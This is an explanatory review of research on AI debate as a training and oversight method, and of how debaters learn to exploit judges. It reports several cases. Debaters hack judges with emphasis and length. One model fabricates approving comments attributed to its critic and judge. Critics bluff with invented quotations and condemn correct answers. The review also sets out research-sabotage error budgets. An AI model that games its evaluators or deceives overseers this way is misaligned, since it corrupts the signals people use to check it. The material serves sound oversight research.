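A judge could ignore every planted contradiction and still be highly accurate. In the ice-cube debate, for example, the judge might vote for Alice after remembering a school experiment with a glass of ice water. The judge would be right, but would have voted the same way if Bob had never contradicted himself.

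## What debaters learn when the verdict is their reward

A judge who picks the right answer 88% of the time, as people did in Khan and colleagues' debates, can still be a poor source of rewards. If the other 12% of verdicts are random mistakes, they average out over thousands of debates, and right answers still earn more reward. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, a debater can learn *judge hacking*, which means winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

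### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose a debater can write plainly or emphatically. Half of its answers are right whichever style it uses, and emphasis adds five points to its chance of winning:

| Style | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Wins on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Emphatic | 65% | 45% | 55% |

This bias changes the verdict in about one debate in 20, a smaller effect than the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues measured after rewriting one side's speeches.

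Training makes a debater repeat whatever wins. In a simplified model where each style's share of the speeches grows in proportion to its win rate, each round multiplies the ratio of emphatic to plain speeches by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. If 1% of the speeches are emphatic at the start, the share reaches 10% after 25 rounds, 54% after 50 and 99% after 100. The debater then wins about 55% of its debates instead of 50%, but half of its answers are still wrong.

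This judge rewards a right answer four times as heavily as emphasis, so training also pushes the debater to be right. But emphasis works on every question, even when the debater lacks the ability to find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this difference in a 2026 experiment. Cutting the training set to a fifth lowered rewards on new problems much more for a model trained on true answers than for one trained on a judge's approval. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, while the mathematical skills needed vary.

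If two debaters with the same role both learn to be emphatic, their advantages cancel, but neither can go back to plain writing without losing. When the roles differ, as with a proposer and a critic, one debater may gain more from a trick than the other.

Researchers therefore need to separately track the debaters' rewards, the judge's accuracy and the accuracy of the proposer's answers. The last matters most if the trained model will later answer questions without a debate.

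### An early gain from training

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave the first evidence that training debaters to win can improve the judge's accuracy. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had not significantly improved it.

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, arguing about stories that the judge couldn't read. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The researchers played out the debate after each one and trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side at the end. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

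Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge also became four percentage points more accurate, although the debaters weren't rewarded for the judge's accuracy. After a consultant was trained, the judge believed it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this change was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first.

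The researchers then had GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training, judge the speeches. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned something more general than what appealed to one particular judge, which is what the consultants seem to have learned. But both judges come from the same company and may share weaknesses, so the high correlation doesn't rule out judge hacking.

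Since the debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy, this experiment doesn't show that training on verdicts teaches debaters to respond to objections. The debaters also couldn't choose which answer to defend, so training could improve only their arguments.

### Choosing the best of many samples

In 2026, several teams let the proposer choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from a large pool of samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate with a single "yes" or "no", and the proposer's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes".

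To imitate a proposer under pressure to win, the researchers drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. In a pool of N solutions ranked from worst to best, this procedure selects the solution with rank r with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers could apply the same selection to the critic by keeping the critiques that lowered the score most.

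They tried this on 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong, covering programming, grid puzzles and computer-checkable proofs. Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's approval but lowered the proposer's accuracy. On the grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by 20 points, so selecting for a weak judge's approval doesn't always lower accuracy.

Adding a critic reduced the judge hacking on the programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programs and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. On the programs and puzzles, debate also beat a proposer with an equally large allowance for thinking, so more text alone doesn't explain the gains there.

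Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference overall. In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers found that most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where they were more likely to contain a working counterexample.

One of these questions shows what such selection can reward. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. In a simple case, a token starts in the middle of a row of three squares and must visit both ends. The program's formula gives 6 moves. One critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique said the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

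The true answer is 5, because the token needs one move to reach an end and an average of four more to reach the other. The second critique was right that the program failed, but its calculation was also wrong. Selecting critiques by the verdict favours the whole critique, including the miscalculation.

The experiment was small, and the judge gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a debater would learn a trick on one question and reuse it on all the others.

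### Critics who learned to condemn everything

A debater trained with reinforcement learning can learn to use the same trick on many questions. Kenton and colleagues discuss another team's experiment from about the same time, in which models learned by debating questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The proposer and critic were both Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge in the main comparison was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

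The proposer's answers became more accurate during training. With the weak judge, they ended up more accurate than those of a model trained without a critic. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. A critic with two turns learned to agree with the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

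A proposer can improve while the judge's verdicts become less accurate, as long as right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are right. At first the judge approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so 84 of its 100 verdicts are correct. After the critic learns to argue against every answer, the judge approves 20% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 35 of its verdicts are now correct, but right answers still earn more because the judge is four times as likely to approve them.

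The signal has nevertheless weakened, since the gap between right and wrong answers has shrunk from 50 points to 15. If a critic got every answer rejected, the proposer would have nothing to learn from. The published comparison also comes from a single set of runs, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain.

### Training with a stronger model and harder problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout and could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

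In the basic version, Alice wrote a solution and the judge read it alone. In the debate version, Bob criticised the solution first. The researchers trained a third model directly on the true answers, which they otherwise used only for measurement.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

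The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. It also kept Alice's accuracy near its peak as training continued, whereas without a critic her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. This stability matters more than the smaller gap, because on tasks without an answer key nobody would know to stop training at the peak.

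To measure the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient. It equals 1 when every verdict is right and is close to 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves, and FN the right answers it rejects.

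For example, suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that approves 70 of them and 10 of the 25 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.58. If Alice learns to win approval for 74 of the right answers and 23 of the wrong ones, the coefficient drops to 0.17. Her share of favourable verdicts rises from 80% to 97%, though her answers are no better. Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern when there was no critic. The coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose, whereas with a critic it stayed stable for much longer.

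The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too high because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used a quarter of the learning rate in the debates to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could itself delay judge hacking. Training without a critic at the same low rate would show how much of the benefit comes from Bob.

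### What Alice and Bob learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to write imaginary comments from Bob or the judge approving her work. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

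In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters in order on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice reasoned that each of the first seven letters might or might not still be waiting, which gives 2^7, or 128, possibilities.

Alice had assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon, but the secretary might already have typed it, or it might arrive later. If k of the first seven letters are waiting, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704. Alice's solution included remarks attributed to Bob and the judge, all agreeing that her answer of 128 was right. The real judge followed her reasoning step by step, repeated the mistake and approved the answer.

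Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when models trained on their own verdicts about school mathematics with their reasoning suppressed. Approval rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

Late in training with a critic, Alice no longer invented approving comments, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped or claims she hadn't justified. In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She found a lower bound on one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob objected that it couldn't, because an equation that needed three positive solutions would then have only one real solution. The judge checked this and rejected Alice's answer.

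Bob also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. He was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but he could get more reward by attacking them. Bob ended up behaving the same way when instructed to make the strongest possible case against Alice.

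The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test because a model that had acquired a dishonest goal through training might not drop it so easily.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used the true answers to reward Bob. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for Bob to learn much from, or too hard to change.

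The judge's task was also harder than checking Bob's objection. The verdict depended only on Alice's final answer, so a judge that accepted the objection might still have to solve the problem. Irving and colleagues' rule that one exposed flaw defeats an argument would spare the judge this work but would also reject some right answers.

### The word limit and its cost

Debate worked in this experiment only because the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs.

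The researchers then reduced Bob's reward when he exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. He could still reason privately at any length before writing. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even short critiques contained bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

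A short critique may give Bob room to say that a step is wrong but not to show the judge why, especially if the error is subtle. The limit also cuts useful detail along with padding. Kenton and colleagues think debate training with current models will probably lead to judge hacking unless researchers restrict the players, and they want restrictions with smaller drawbacks.

Changing only the format of Alice's solutions didn't work. When the researchers asked her for short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, Alice hacked the judge faster than before.

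### A weaker judge and bolder bluffs

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem by itself. Bob then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question. His valid criticisms usually pointed out something she had copied incorrectly.

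These tactics often swayed the judge. Letting Alice give a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In one debate, Bob asked the judge to look carefully at a calculation without naming an error in it. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge approved her correct answer.

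Her rebuttals also became more theatrical, with capital letters and accusations against Bob. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without rebuttals. A reply can therefore help the judge even when both debaters are learning bad habits.

Kenton and colleagues would keep only Alice's first answer when people use the trained model, so they argue that most of these habits don't matter. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible for a client, guilty or not. Alice has to write a solution that survives his attack, and if he sometimes lies, she has even more reason to be clear.

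This argument is reasonable if the aim is to improve answers to mathematics problems. But Alice and Bob are the same network with different instructions, so rewarding Bob for inventing quotations changes the model that later answers as Alice. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for cheating in one setting may start misbehaving in others. Measuring accuracy in mathematics doesn't test whether Bob's bluffing has that effect. They acknowledge that his behaviour "does not necessarily inspire confidence", and list reducing it as a goal for future work.

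### Why the training experiments disagree

A critic kept the judge reliable in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment but made the judge less reliable in the MATH experiment. In both, a critic could improve the proposer's answers when the judge was weaker than the debaters, so the results differ mainly in how the critic affected the verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues blame the easier problems. Before training, the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why the other team handicapped it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their own model started with much more to learn about solving problems and criticising solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the parameters.

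This explanation fits Elasky and colleagues' proposal that a critic helps only if it recognises right answers better than the judge does. If the judge already classifies nearly every solution correctly, the critic has little true information to add and can gain mostly by misleading the judge. But the MATH team also tried the Qwen model as judge, and although its verdicts were almost perfect at the start, the critic hacked it more slowly than the weak judge. So the judge's strength seems to matter at least as much as the difficulty of the problems.

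The length of the critiques may explain more of the difference. A critique in the MATH experiment could run to 768 tokens, several times Kenton and colleagues' limits. When they removed their limits, their critic came to dominate too. Speaking order is a weaker explanation because Bob spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, just as the critic always did in the MATH experiment.

The teams also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment saw little overall benefit from selecting stronger critiques. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with an unchanging critic did no better than training without one, and they conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Both results could be correct, since a long training run gives Alice many more chances to find a fixed critic's blind spots than selecting among 50 solutions does.

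The MATH experiment and Kenton and colleagues' experiment used different models, problems and length limits, so we can't tell by comparing them which difference mattered most. Repeating the MATH experiment with 100-word critiques would test whether length was the main cause. Running Kenton and colleagues' debates with a fixed critic and then with a trained one, at the same learning rate, would test whether the benefits of training Bob outweigh the bad habits it teaches him.

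## Scoring sheets, juries and other aids for the judge

Kenton and colleagues kept their critic from overwhelming the judge by limiting its word count, but the limit also cut useful detail. Researchers could instead let the debaters argue without such limits and make the judge's task easier.

### Scoring coherence and responsiveness

With a scoring sheet, the judge rates each debater's coherence and responsiveness as well as naming a winner. If the judge's instructions only list these qualities, nobody can tell which one decided the verdict. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), for example, instructed a model judge to consider logical consistency, rebuttals, coherence and persuasiveness, among other things, but the judge only announced a winner. Separate scores would let researchers test whether a judge's verdicts follow coherence or something else.

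In the ice-cube debate, the judge might use one line of the sheet to rate whether Bob said how much water the cube pushes aside. He didn't, so he should score badly on that line even if the judge believes the glass will overflow.

Researchers could also add the scores to the reward, but they would have to decide how much weight to give conduct. Suppose a debater's reward is the judge's probability for its answer plus k times a conduct score between 0 and 1. Alice argues for the right answer and gets a probability of 0.7, but her conduct score is also only 0.7 because she had to correct a slip. Bob tells a consistent false story and gets a probability of 0.3 and a conduct score of 0.9. Alice's lead shrinks from 0.4 at k = 0 to 0.2 at k = 1, and Bob's reward is higher when k is above 2. ArgRank, which scored debaters on how well their statements supported one another, could also favour a consistent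 falsehood.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models' scores for speeches match those of human judges. The researchers used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, some by expert human debaters and the rest by older automated systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers gave 23 models the same task.

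Some models agreed with individual human raters as closely as the raters agreed with one another. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did consistently worse, and so did o3, one of the most advanced models tested. Asking models to justify the score in a sentence or two before giving it helped most of the larger models slightly and made some of the smaller ones worse.

The strong judges ranked speeches much as people did but scored weak speeches more harshly. Qwen-2.5-72B and people both gave the human debaters about 4. But Qwen gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. If researchers used raw scores as rewards, the size of the reward would depend on which judge they chose, even when the judges agreed about which speech was better.

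Five of the best judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, though no people rated the new speeches. One judge's explanations described the GPT-4.1 speeches as the clearest and most coherent. But these speeches had tidy paragraphs and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings, and Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that style contributed to the high scores. A debater rewarded for coherence might therefore learn to improve the layout of its speeches.

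The experiment doesn't show whether judges can score coherence separately from persuasiveness, because each rating combined relevance, style, factual accuracy and strength of argument. It doesn't test responsiveness either, since an opening speech has nothing to respond to.

### Checklists in family courts

The National Council of Juvenile and Family Court Judges (NCJFCJ), an American organisation, tested a checklist called a "benchcard" in real courtrooms. It is designed for the first hearing in a child-protection case, when a judge decides where the child should stay. It lists questions for the judge to ask aloud, such as what prevents the child from going home that day, and questions to consider privately, such as how the court's past contact with the family has influenced the judge.

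In NCJFCJ's *Right from the Start* (2011), researchers randomly assigned judges in Los Angeles, Omaha and Portland to use the card or work without it. Judges with the card covered 90% of the topics in national guidelines, compared with 32% for the others. Judges also placed more children with parents or relatives after they started using the card, but this was a before-and-after comparison, and child-protection agencies may have changed their practice in the meantime.

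The effect on placements didn't last. Gonzalez and Summers (2014), in *Assessing the Long-Term Effects of Courts Catalyzing Change Preliminary Protective Hearing Benchcard*, followed 405 cases from Los Angeles and Portland, most of them until they closed. The card had "minimal impact" on placement decisions and case outcomes. After closure, 16% of the cases heard by judges who used the card led to a new petition, compared with 5% in the control group. Gonzalez and Summers warn that results from a single study could be a statistical anomaly, and suggest that judges may not have carried the card's practices into later hearings.

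The card clearly changed what judges asked, but there is little evidence that it improved their decisions. A checklist for debate judges might have the same limitation. It could remind the judge to look for unanswered questions, much as Rogers and Norton helped listeners by keeping the question on the screen. But Bob could learn to seem responsive by opening with "to answer Alice's question directly" and then talking about the seas.

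Evidence from courts is also limited. Lopes (2025), in *Debiasing Strategies and Judicial Decision-Making*, notes that few experiments on unconscious bias have used real judges. In those that have, judges did no better than laypeople on standard tests. Lopes adds that courts rarely give judges timely feedback. Debate researchers can provide it by including questions with known answers and telling their judges afterwards when they were wrong.

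### Juries and shared mistakes

A jury can be more accurate than any of its members. Suppose five jurors vote independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683,

or about 68%. With 25 jurors, it would be about 85%. This result is known as the Condorcet jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

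Voting also makes judgement worse when each juror is wrong more often than right. If each juror is right 40% of the time, the majority vote is right about 32% of the time with five jurors and about 15% of the time with 25.

Jurors who are usually right can still do worse than chance on questions that appeal to a common false intuition. Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones:

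| Share of questions that are misleading | One judge is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 84% |
| 20% | 62% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 46% | 43% |
| 100% | 30% | 16% |

When 20% of the questions are misleading, the jury improves overall accuracy by eight points, but its accuracy on the misleading questions falls from 30% to 16%. A debater trained to win therefore has a reason to make more debates depend on misleading points.

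Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. A jury helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but it can amplify errors when jurors share a bias.

The reward rule affects how much a debater gains from a bias the jurors share. Suppose a trick raises a debater's chance of persuading each of five jurors from 50% to 60%. If the majority decides the reward, the debater's chance of winning rises by 18 points. If the reward is the share of votes, the expected gain is only 10 points. Averaging votes reduces random noise without magnifying the bias, but doesn't remove it.

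Model judges share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies a task close to checking coherence. The models had to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

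effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

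All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the mistakes on those items, a model reported a contradiction that most people didn't see. A panel like this could unanimously penalise an honest debater for a contradiction that isn't there. Some of these disagreements between models and people may be due to ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

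Human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes across the three sets, so human juries may gain more from voting than panels of models do. This fits Carro and colleagues' experiment, in which voting helped groups of three people but generally did not help panels of models.

Jurors should also vote before they talk. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether computer programs were correct, first separately and then after seeing one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a usable answer in every round, unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, and 96.3% of changed votes followed the majority the model had seen.

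Persuasion explains little of the increase in unanimity. Asking the models to reconsider without showing them any other views produced about 80% of it, and showing them verdicts without reasons produced about 92%. The sample had a larger share of easy cases than the original 600 programs, because models often failed to give a usable answer on the contested ones.

The exchange also removed a useful sign of error, the split vote. Among the original 600 programs, the panel was right on 65.3% of those where it split four to three and 85.5% of the rest. Researchers could use such splits to decide which debates need a closer look, but by the end of Shu's experiment, every remaining wrong verdict was unanimous.

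### Small checks with known error rates

A judge could also make several small decisions instead of one large one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a setting in which a person questions a single model, as in consultancy. The person accepts the model's claim only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails.

For example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no overlap between a speaker's two sessions, then draws one at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule violates at least one of the J requirements, the organiser draws a violated one with probability at least 1/J. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J, whatever the model says.

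The organiser might also misread the records. If c is the smallest chance that the person performs a check correctly, a false claim passes each check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

Multiplying this figure across the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. Each added check lowers that limit but creates another chance to reject a true claim. The table shows this trade-off for checks with q = 0.5, assuming that the model always answers adequately when its claim is true.

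| Chance of performing each check correctly | Checks needed to limit false acceptance to 5% | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |

Several small checks can be better than one complete check if each is easy enough. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with the same total effort. They assume that a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so a false result could pass up to 6.2% of the time. Five quicker random tests lower that maximum to 3.3% and still accept a true result at least 91.1% of the time. However, the figures for mental effort are assumptions, and the direct method also meets the targets if it takes half the effort assumed.

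As with obfuscated arguments, random checks work poorly when a long list contains only one error. With one conflict among 100 requirements, even a perfect checker would need 299 random draws to limit the chance of false acceptance to 5%.

A more basic problem with coherence checks is that a careful liar can pass all of them. Then q is 1, and passing is no evidence that the answer is true. These checks help when a false answer forces an inconsistency, or when they lead to a fact the judge can test, as in the debate about counting primes.

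Zhang and colleagues don't measure how reliably people perform any of these checks, and their simulations used only models. The value of c must also hold for every answer the model might give, including answers designed to confuse the person, so researchers would need to test people on such answers before relying on the guarantee.

### How much error a safety case allows

Buhl and colleagues outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that was trained through debate and does research inside an AI company. The argument allows for some bad verdicts. Random errors should cancel out during training, but systematic errors must stay within a limit, both in people's judgements and in the model that imitates those judgements.

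Trial debates on mathematics could show how often people are wrong, though the results might not apply to subjects without known answers. Buhl and colleagues leave open how much systematic error is acceptable.

The limit depends partly on how much harm the agent's mistakes could do. In their example, the agent works in an isolated datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which the developers reset everything. The researchers assume that each mistake could be as harmful as possible, then ask whether the agent could make enough of them to sabotage the research. If the agent takes 10,000 actions per session and sabotage requires 100 harmful ones, an error rate of 0.5% would allow 50 on average, while 2% would allow 200. A real safety case would also have to consider how far a session could depart from the average.

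These are the agent's error rates. A judge's accuracy doesn't directly determine them, because the agent could learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors.

Shared errors also weaken the final safeguard, in which developers hold several debates about the agent's finished paper and use the paper only if it passes all of them. If there are five debates and each independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. But if every debate would miss the flaw for the same reason, repeating the debate doesn't help.

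In 2025 Irving, a co-author of the safety case, proposed several ways to reduce systematic human error, including giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. For example, Alice might block Bob's appeal to what everyone knows about melting ice and the sea.

But Bob could try to block Alice's true claim that the meltwater exactly fills the space the cube had taken up, arguing that people have poor intuitions about floating objects. A judge with that bias might rule wrongly on his objection. Trial debates with known answers could provide evidence about which kinds of claim mislead people, so that the ruling would not depend on the judge's own intuition.
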